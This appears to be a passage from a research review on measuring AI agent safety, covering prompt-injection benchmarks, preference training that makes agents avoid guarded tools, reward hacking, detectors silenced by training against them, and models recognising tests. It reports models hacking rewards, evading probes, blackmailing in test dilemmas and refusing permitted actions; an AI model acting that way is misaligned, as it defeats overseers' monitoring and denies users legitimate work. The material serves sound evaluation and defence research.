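| Before training | Off | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Before training | On | 39.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| After training | Off | 9.2% | 0.4% | 40.0% |
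| After training | On | 8.8% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

The share of runs with an intervention fell from 39.2% to 8.8%, and forbidden proposals with the gate off fell by almost as much. The two measures should agree closely, for the same reason as in the robot tests. Yu excluded runs that exceeded the model's context limit, which may explain the small differences.

The gate-off runs measure how often attacks succeed without protection, which the gate's log could not show. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal came about, regardless of the gate's rules. If the agent had only learned to disguise forbidden calls, the log would have recorded fewer of them, but attacks would have kept succeeding. Attacks almost stopped succeeding, which is good evidence that the agent had not merely learned to evade the gate.

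Yu nevertheless recommends keeping the gate, because the trained agent still proposed something forbidden in about one run in eleven. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by a similar amount, with forbidden proposals falling from 37.3% of runs to 10.2%, but it completed only 38.0% of tasks, down from 48.6%.

A model does not always keep behaving well when a safeguard used in training is removed. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a safety prompt and tested it without one. GRPO barely changed the rate of unsafe responses, from 15.4% to 15.2%, while their own method reduced it to 9.9%.

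### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar tasks

The agent could have learned to recognise the wording of the training attacks, so Yu tested it with a different attack template, the standard text that presents the planted instruction. Forbidden calls appeared in 37.7% of the untrained agent's runs and 11.0% of the trained agent's. For the agent trained on failures without a forbidden call, the rate was still 33.2%.

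Yu also trained an agent on only the banking and travel tasks and tested it on the office tasks, which have their own rules. The share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for an agent trained on all three groups of tasks. Most of the improvement involved two tools that the office and travel tasks share. Runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and runs with a forbidden calendar entry fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. The results were mixed for tools found only in the office tasks. Forbidden email deletions stopped, but runs with a forbidden file deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

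The agent therefore seems to have learned something more general than a list of bad calls, perhaps to distrust targets that the user has not named. *AgentLTL* found similar transfer when it used its rules as a training reward. Compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points on task patterns absent from training. In Yu's tests, however, the attackers' goals in the banking, travel and office tasks were the same in training and testing, except where Yu excluded the office tasks altogether. Yu also wrote the travel and office policies with the attackers' goals for those tasks in mind.

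### One tool, two possible targets

To test whether the agent could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones, Yu collected 41 matched contexts. Each is the start of a training-task conversation, cut off where the agent could use a guarded tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. In a payment task, the permitted target might be a recipient the user had named, and the forbidden target one an attacker had planted. The agent generated its next turn, and Yu recorded which call it made, if any.

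| Agent | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8 (19.5%) | 23 (56.1%) | 10 (24.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 (75.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6 (14.6%) | 8 (19.5%) | 27 (65.9%) |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 (75.6%) |

The agent stopped making forbidden calls but still made permitted ones, so it had learned more than to avoid every guarded tool. But the larger model made 23 fewer forbidden calls and only 2 more permitted ones, while the number of cases with neither rose by 21, so on balance inaction replaced most of the forbidden calls. All ten of its permitted calls were payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar entry, even when permitted.

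The result is also imprecise because the test used only 41 contexts. Zero forbidden calls in 41 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 7% on the rate of forbidden calls, and an increase from 8 permitted calls to 10 could easily be chance. Thirteen of the conversation openings also appeared in the larger model's rejected training runs, so the test partly overlapped with its training. The smaller model had no such overlap and also made no forbidden calls.

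Yu trained one comparison agent on successful attacks, cutting each attack short after the first call that changed something. This agent made 17 permitted calls, more than any other, so a test of usefulness alone would have ranked it first. But it also made 6 forbidden calls.

### Tools the agent stopped using

The avoidance was clearer on tasks excluded from training. With the gate off, the larger model made 11 permitted money transfers in 45 banking runs before training (24.4 per 100 runs) and 1 afterwards (2.2 per 100). Some of the original 11 may have been attacks, because the rules permit a payment to anyone already in the account's history, but the agent had also almost stopped using the transfer tool.

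In the travel tasks, permitted calendar entries fell from 16.7 per 100 runs to none. Both travel test tasks that required the agent to change something needed a calendar entry, and the agent's success on them fell from 64.3% to zero. Across all three task groups, average success on tasks requiring a change fell only from 21.5% to 21.1%, because the office tasks improved.

The agent had come to avoid the tools that the gate guarded, even for legitimate uses. It had not become passive in general, since its use of two file tools that no rule covered stayed about the same. File creation, for example, went from 8.4 to 8.0 calls per 100 runs.

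### Why training needs both permitted and forbidden examples

Suppose, as a simplified case, that every rejected run contains a forbidden transfer and no chosen run contains any transfer. Two policies behave identically except in how they handle transfers. The first never makes one. The second pays only recipients the user has named, and none of the chosen runs calls for such a payment. Both policies give the chosen runs the same probability and make the forbidden transfers equally unlikely. The DPO loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both, and training on these data does not favor the second policy, which is more useful.

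A chosen run with a permitted transfer favors the policy that pays only named recipients over the policy that never pays anyone, because the second policy makes that run very improbable. But if the data contained only permitted transfers, a policy that paid everyone would fit them as well as one that paid only named recipients. An action must therefore appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts before a model can learn the boundary between them from the data.

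Yu found no legitimate use of the money-transfer tool among the safe training runs. The agent had made some legitimate calls to it in a task where the user asked it to pay a bill that contained the account number. But the gate refused those calls because the user had not typed the account number, so they could not serve as chosen runs. The gate's rule was stricter than the user's request, and the agent learned that strictness in training.

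Including examples of both kinds is not always enough. Yu's pool of runs contained 25 legitimate calendar entries in the travel tasks, but the agent still stopped making them. Yu then rebuilt the pairs from the larger pool, limiting the forbidden examples for each tool to twice its legitimate uses. Overall success rose to 43.9%, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a change. A model with some prior knowledge of payments may also not need both kinds of examples. In the matched contexts, the agent made some permitted transfers despite the lack of legitimate examples, probably because its earlier training had taught it what a payment request looks like.

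Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the gate before any training, to look for refusals of actions the user had requested. In this case, 71 successful runs contained a call that the gate would deny, and in 26 of them that call was the requested action.

### Zero violations in zero writes

The most extreme avoidance occurred in a separate experiment with a simulated airline assistant, which had to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The untrained agent made 3.2 changes per conversation, and 88.5% of them broke a rule. After several stages of training that ended with DPO, the agent committed no violations in 60 test conversations, but it also made no booking changes. Yu reports this vacuous pass as "0 of 0 writes".

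Checking task success might not have caught this. The final agent completed 31.7% of its tasks, more than the untrained agent's 21.7%. The benchmark measures success by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an agent that changes nothing can pass wherever the right outcome is no change. The drop is visible only when compared with the agent from the previous training stage, which completed 40.0%. Yu attributes the collapse to the rejected runs, which consisted mostly of the kinds of changes the tasks required.

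In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call this outcome the inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty for violations and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. To prevent this, they keep the task reward, add a reward for the compliant version of each action, and start training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. This gives the agent the permitted examples that Yu's banking agent lacked.

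Tests of the penalty used command-line tasks, where violations included deleting files destructively. The agent trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on task success alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per task, compared with the other agent's 4, so inaction can't explain the improvement. But both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that usually succeeds.

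Agents can also avoid tools without any training against a gate. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 requests for data they were not supposed to access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

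Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, since using no tools is often the right response to a forbidden request. Counting only runs with a tool call leaves out every such refusal. To distinguish refusal from passivity, a tester has to check whether the model uses the same tools when the request is legitimate.

### Compliance through incompetence

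An agent may also follow a rule because it can't carry out the action that would break it. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested six models over 1,440 runs in a small grid world where the task was always to reach a green square. Only some runs included a safety rule, such as never picking up the blue key. In only half of the layouts could the agent reach the square without breaking the rule.

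Llama 4 Scout obeyed the blue-key rule in 95% of runs, while the more capable Llama 4 Maverick obeyed it in only 30%. Potham attributes the difference to Scout's general inability to pick things up. Maverick could pick things up, so it broke the rule more often, and the weaker model looked much safer when judged by violations alone.

Even when an agent deliberately obeyed a rule, it often failed to reach the goal by a permitted route. In a layout with a simple detour around forbidden red tiles, average success fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed every rule in every run, but reached the goal in only about 40% of the layouts that had a permitted route. The runs without the rule make these results interpretable because they show whether the model could do the task at all. Each model had only ten runs per layout and condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

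Incompetence can also hide an agent's willingness to follow an attacker. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions on simulated websites and recorded whether an agent began to follow them and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Agents using OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's task in 85.7% of cases and finished it in 16.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 51.2% and 2.4%. These are old models, and the protection that incompetence gives disappears when a developer installs a more capable one.

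Caution can have a similar effect on the count. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off financial requests that lacked details. A new prompt told the agent that it had enough information to act, which reduced the inaction and made the attack tests more informative. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries it out exactly, so the attack counts as a failure if the agent tries to pay the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account.

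### Attempted and completed violations

Yu and colleagues (a different Yu) tried to measure attempts and effects separately in their study of tool affordance. They asked Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B to make transfers in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. None of the requests contained an attack. Some were plain, while others were ambiguous, required arithmetic, appealed to authority or described an emergency.

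Each model received every request in three versions. In one, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in "Hard World", but only recorded them and let them through in "Soft World". With 50 requests of each of the five kinds, there were 1,500 tests in total.

Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text. With tools, its violation rate ranged from 12% for emergencies to 85% for ambiguous requests, and was 63% even for plain ones. Its text refusals were therefore a poor predictor of its actions. On requests that required arithmetic, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in Hard World and completed a violation in 41% of cases in Soft World.

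The two rates come from separate versions of the bank, and Soft World did not block anything, so the gap between them does not support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe intentions. The models always chose their most probable output, so the same request should have produced the same first proposal in both versions. But in the paper's example, the agent proposed a single transfer of $2,000 in Hard World and two transfers of $1,000 in Soft World.

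The gap may partly reflect how they counted. The effect rate is exactly half the attempt rate, and the paper gives a sample of 100 for this comparison, although each version had only 50 such requests. If they divided the violations in Soft World by the runs in both versions, the true effect rate there would also be 82%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The 82% is still strong evidence that the model attempted forbidden transfers, but the two figures don't measure how many a gate would stop.

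Cartagena and Teixeira made a better comparison by changing only the gate. They ran the same scenarios with no gate, with a gate that only recorded calls, and with one that blocked them. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The share of runs with a forbidden attempt changed by at most 4.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study that could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points. We should expect no clear change in attempts from models with frozen weights.

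### What to measure alongside a zero

These experiments suggest measuring forbidden attempts with the gate off, permitted uses of the same tools, and task success together. The table compares agents before and after Yu's training, and Li and Shi's agents without and with a penalty for violations. The figures for Yu's agents come from tests with the gate off.

| Agent | Forbidden actions | Permitted actions | Tasks completed |
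|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, banking | 37.8% → 0% of runs | Transfers: 24.4 → 2.2 per 100 runs | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Yu, travel | 45.2% → 0% of runs | Calendar entries: 16.7 → 0 per 100 runs | 33.3% → 16.7% |
| Yu, airline | 2.8 → 0 changes per run | Booking changes: 0.4 → 0 per run | 21.7% → 31.7% |
| Li and Shi, command line | 3.71 → 0.66 per run | Productive actions: about 4 → 13 per run | 12.2% → 9.7% |

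All three of Yu's agents reached zero forbidden actions, but they also nearly or completely stopped using the guarded tool. Task success fell only in the travel test; it stayed the same in banking and rose in the airline test. Overall success rates can hide the problem when many tasks don't require the guarded tool, so testers should also report success separately for the tasks that do.

For the payment agent, a tester could write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the user named the recipient, then run them in a sandbox with the gate off. If the agent has learned the boundary, it will pay the named recipients about as often as it did before training and won't pay the others. If it pays nobody, running the same cases on the untrained agent shows whether it could ever make the payments, which helps distinguish avoidance from incompetence. By the rule of three, an agent would have to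 decline about 300 independent invitations to pay a recipient the user hadn't named, without a failure, before the tester could put its failure rate on such cases below 1%.

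## Silent detectors after training against the detector

Yu could tell that the trained agent had stopped following attackers' instructions, and had not just stopped triggering the gate, because AgentDojo recorded successful attacks separately from the gate's verdicts. Without such a record, a fall in alarms after training could mean either that fewer attacks succeeded or that the gate missed more of them.

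The most detailed experiments on this involve reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding model gets a wrong program marked as correct. The detectors in these experiments raise alarms during training but block nothing, so their alarms correspond to gate activations.

### What a penalty on alarms rewards

Suppose an answer earns a reward R, and each alarm costs c. Training then maximises

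R − c · A

where A is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. A is zero for honest work, and it is also zero for a hack that the detector misses. The penalty treats the two alike, so R decides between them, and R often favours the hack.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give figures that show when a penalty makes hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and an alarm subtracted 3. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points, and an honest attempt earned 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25.

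Honesty earns more reward there, but only while the detector keeps working. If the detector catches a share q of the hacks, a hack earns an average reward of 3.5 − 3q, which equals 1.25 when q is 75%. Once training pushes the catch rate below 75%, hacking earns more again.

The simulated detector made its errors at random, so nothing the model learned could change q. Real detectors did worse, and most runs that penalized their alarms still ended in hacking. A simulated detector with only 70% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that were at least 70% accurate before training. Accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work once a model was trained against it.

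Checking with a second detector may not help much. One of the real detectors was a larger language model that judged each answer. In three runs that trained against it, its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

A heavy penalty can also make the model useless. With the heaviest penalty, scaled to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only incorrect answers. But Wong and colleagues found other penalties that worked. When the model wrote short biographies and could hack by inventing facts, a basic judge made no difference. A stronger judge with a lower alarm threshold, combined with easier tasks, cut hacking by 86 percentage points.

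### Two ways to train against one detector

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, used the same detector in two ways. Their model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote Python programs for contest problems, and flawed testing software scored them. The model's instructions described the flaws and prohibited exploiting them, and at first it almost never did so. A version trained with 360 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning exploited them on 24 of 64 problems.

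The detector is based on Representational Effective Theory (RET), a method that compresses a model's internal activity at each token, or piece of text, into a short list of numbers. RET chooses numbers that help predict the next token's numbers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained one of these numbers to score hacking from 0 to 1. They trained it before any hacking had emerged, by running the original model on examples of hacking and honest work that another model had written. An answer triggers an alarm if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7.

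They then froze the detector and trained the model against it. Their first method, reward shaping, gives −4 to every token that the detector scores above 0.5. The remaining tokens receive +4 if the answer passes the tests without an alarm, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a small reward for formatting, a 1,000-token hack that passes the tests, with 50 tokens scoring above 0.7 and the rest below 0.5, averages −0.2 per token. An honest failure would average 0, and an honest success 4. A hack with no flagged tokens would also average 4, so reward shaping still rewards hacks that the detector misses.

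The other method, a direct loss penalty, leaves the reward alone and adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_RL + λ · (1/N) · Σ φ

L_RL is the ordinary loss, N is the number of tokens the model generated, and λ is the weight on the penalty term. The sum adds a penalty φ for each token whose score exceeds a threshold. Each training step computes how the model's trainable parameters affect the detector's score and adjusts them to lower it. A hack that passes the tests still earns its full reward.

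Each version ran three times with different random seeds, for 720 steps each time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried two simpler detectors: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, and a difference-of-means score, which compares that activity with the averages for hacking and honest text. They measured hacking independently of the detectors, using fixed rules that looked for known exploits in the final answers.

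| Training method | Detector | Hacking over 720 steps | Alarms on known hacks at step 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | RET | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Reward shaping | Linear probe | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Loss penalty | RET, score from one number | Low for about 300 steps, then suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Loss penalty | RET, score from the whole list | Near zero in two runs, suppression failed in one | None |
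| Loss penalty | Linear probe | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Loss penalty | Difference of means | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |

On problems that were not in the training set, models trained with reward shaping wrote more working, honest programs than the original model or a model trained without a detector, so incompetence does not explain the good results from reward shaping.

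### Replaying known hacks

The last column of the table comes from a known-positive replay. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had 553 labelled answers from the model that had learned to hack, of which 278 were hacks and 275 were not. On that model, the RET detector had flagged all 278 hacks and 14 of the other answers. They fed the same 553 answers through each newly trained model and applied the same frozen detector to its internal activity. The text and the detector had not changed, so any change in the alarms had to come from how the new model processed the text.

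After reward shaping, both detectors still flagged nearly all the known hacks and raised few false alarms. After the direct loss penalties, four detectors in three runs each had 3,336 opportunities to flag a known hack, and none raised an alarm.

The detector was also silent in the two runs where hacking had stayed near zero. An operator who watched only the alarms in those runs would have correctly believed that the model was behaving well. But the silence was no longer evidence of good behavior, because the detector would have missed hacks like the known ones if they had returned.

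The detectors may have kept some of their information. After training with the loss penalty, the RET detector that used a single number still had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking token scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99% of the time. But the scores no longer set off the alarm at its original thresholds. Resetting the thresholds might bring the alarms back, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu have not tested whether this would keep hacking down as training continued.

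The experiment does not establish that developers can safely put a detector in the reward but not in the loss, because reward shaping also took away the reward for a detected hack, while the loss penalty left it in place. Wong and colleagues found that penalties on the reward can also weaken a detector. They ran the same text through the original model and the trained model and compared a probe's scores, which amounts to a replay with a graded result. They had built one probe from three earlier training runs, and its scores did not shift when they repeated those runs with the probe in place. In seven new runs, its scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the probe was still suppressing hacking.

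A replay tests only whether the detector recognises old examples, and a retrained model may produce hacks that look different. If the detector catches all 278 examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.1%, but only for hacks of the same kind. Developers should also keep the examples out of training, or the model could learn to pass the replay as well.

### One reading, very different behaviour

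Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a low detector score can reveal little even when the training set-up stays the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short programs, using one visible test to determine the reward and keeping a few other tests hidden. A program counted as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two of their detectors, SCL and Cut, scored the model's unfinished reasoning, and a high score reduced the reward. They ran the training three times with each detector, changing only the random seed.

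| Detector and run | Median detector score | Hacks | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| SCL, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| SCL, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Cut, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Cut, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Cut, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The averages were no more helpful than the medians, and only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. Cut's average score was 0.02 in the run with 93% hacking, and 0.13 and 0.15 in the two runs with far less. Three runs per detector are too few to estimate how often training ends badly, but they show that a detector's reading can be the same whether or not it does.

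Zhou and Tao's third detector, a probe, was silent even though the model ended up hacking in 95% to 97% of its answers. Training can't have caused this, because the probe's score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. In an advance check, the probe had been applied to the model's activity at the end of the program and had distinguished hacks from honest answers fairly well. During training, the software applied it later, after a short question and answer about truthfulness, where it gave no usable signal.

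The cause here was a broken detector, not learned avoidance. Replaying the examples before training would have exposed the fault, provided that they went through the same software as the training run. Replaying them at both the start and the end of training can therefore distinguish a detector that never worked from one that training has silenced.

### Replay and an independent measure of harm

Replay shows whether the detector can still respond. Determining whether the model is causing harm requires a separate measurement that does not rely on the detector. The two results combine to give four cases, and the experiments above include an example of each.

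| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| **Known positives still raise alarms** | Silence agrees with the behaviour, as after reward shaping with RET | The harm now takes a form the detector misses |
| **Known positives raise no alarms** | The behaviour is good but the detector is useless, as in two of the loss-penalty runs | The detector is blind to continuing harm, as in the other loss-penalty runs |

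The top right case occurred when Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The model still learned to hack, but the probe's scores for a given text did not shift, so a replay would have given the same result as before training.

The payment agent's gate can end up in the same position if the agent learns to send money out under a familiar name. The gate doesn't use the model's internal activity, so retraining the model cannot change how the gate classifies a particular transfer, and the gate would pass every replay. Only the bank's own record of who received the money could reveal the avoidance. Retraining alone can make a detector that uses the model's internal activity fail a replay, so developers need to repeat the replay after every update.

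The independent measure can also have gaps. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the RET score to steer a model as it wrote its answers. At several settings, a second language model reviewed the answers and found none of the known exploits, but some cheating of another kind.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

A behavioural test is also a detector, and developers can train against it. The unwanted behaviour may then stop in the test without stopping elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

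They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on the responses in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses under extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the model made the same choices but was more likely to explain them, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of training text reduced it to about 1%.

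The model's behaviour on the test had improved, so this was not detector avoidance. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differed in other ways.

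Training generalised further with another set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, without using tools or making a decision itself. This set matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate on the original test was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

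Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment even though the documents did not resemble the test. In related experiments, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking where the training environment encourages it, so these results do not solve the problem of silenced detectors.

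What a model learned earlier can also affect how far its avoidance extends. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Similarly, two payment agents trained on the same bills could both reach an activation rate of zero but respond differently to a kind of fraud that neither had seen.

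If a developer has trained the payment agent on bills with planted instructions, testing it on more bills of that type mainly shows whether the training worked. Testing it on fraud that arrives another way, such as in a forged message from a colleague, would show more about whether the agent has learned to check who asked for a payment.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that developers have never trained on may mislead them if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model may write that it is being tested, or its awareness may show only in its internal activity.

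Recent models show more awareness of being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic found that the model said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical review by cheema (2026), gives figures for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits with interpretability tools, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

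These percentages do not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might take a harmful step because it believes the consequences are fictional. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, recognising every test would not make its results less reliable.

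Suppose an audit of 1,000 independent cases finds no violations, and the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices in 43% of them. If awareness makes no difference to violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, those 430 cases provide no evidence about its behaviour at other times. The bound from the remaining 570 is about 0.5%, assuming they resemble the situations the model will meet in use. They may not, because the cases a model recognises as tests could be the ones with the strongest temptations, and the audit would then provide the least evidence about the cases that matter most.

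A tester could measure the effect directly by running matched cases that differ only in how much they look like a test. For the payment agent, one version of a case might use obviously invented names and round sums, while the other uses realistic bills and an ordinary account history. If the agent makes forbidden transfers only in the realistic version, it made none in the artificial one because it recognised the test. If it makes none in either version, the tester still has to check that it did not recognise both as tests.

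## Evidence from inside the model: suppressed or absent

A model that recognises a behavioural test may act differently in use, so researchers can also examine what its weights still contain. Suppose the payment agent has stopped proposing transfers to strangers. If its weights still hold everything needed to propose them, training has only suppressed the behaviour, which is a form of learned avoidance. Otherwise, the behaviour is absent and the agent is incapable of it. Neither is structural exclusion, because the design does not stop later training from bringing the behaviour back.

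Whether a behaviour is suppressed or absent matters most when the weights change. A suppressed behaviour can return after a little further training, sometimes on an unrelated task, but a model has to learn an absent one from scratch.

To test whether a missing behaviour is suppressed or absent, researchers train a copy of the model on that behaviour and measure how much training it takes to appear. If the copy learns it much faster than a comparison model that never had it, the earlier training had only suppressed it. If both models take about equally long, that is evidence of absence. The comparison model is essential because related knowledge also speeds up learning, just as a Spanish speaker can pick up Italian quickly without ever having known it.

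### A thin change over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They taught small models to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count b's in strings that always held one more b than a. A model could do this by counting a's and adding one. Models with little earlier practice on b's seem to have done this, because they could count a's again after the researchers disabled 5 to 15 neurons. The researchers call this kind of small added change a wrapper.

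They also took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two of the methods they used to remove twists.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
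|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists removed by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The bottom two rows are the most informative because both models start at 12%. Counting twists at that point could not have distinguished them, but after 30 steps one wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the other in 31%. The percentages are rough, since almost all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. But a finer measure, how well each model predicted stories with twists, supports the same conclusion. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a level that the comparison models never did.

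### Toxic language that a model bypasses

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside a model after DPO, the preference training Yu used on the banking agent. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small and now old model, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

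Before training the model with DPO, Lee and colleagues found vectors in its weights that make toxic words more likely when something triggers them. To check that the vectors affect the output, they subtracted them one at a time from the original model's internal activity, and the toxicity score fell to between 0.245 and 0.305. DPO left the vectors almost unchanged, but tiny shifts across many layers moved the model's activity away from the patterns that trigger them. When Lee and colleagues made the vectors active again, the score returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

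Jain and colleagues' wrappers were in a few neurons, while this change was spread thinly through the whole network. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a term in preference training that penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour. An auditor therefore can't count on finding suppression in one place.

A similar bypass may explain how Yu's agent learned to avoid most forbidden calls from only a few hundred examples, but the gate-off results cannot confirm this or rule it out.

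### Facts that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods try to erase particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information has gone if

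I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights would differ only by chance.

To estimate this, they applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. Retraining could not have taught the model the test facts, so any it recovered had survived in the weights. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level reached by a model that had not undergone unlearning.

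The result was different for invented birthdays Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy, so its accuracy was below 35%, close to the 31.2% reached by a model that had never seen the birthdays. Tests that add facts and then remove them can thus make an unlearning method look better than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that models handling both text and images forget knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning.

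A low recovery rate does not prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also requires unrelated facts, so it does not suit a skill such as coding. It would not suit the payment agent's avoidance either, because an agent that was trained to obey some planted instructions might learn to obey the rest.

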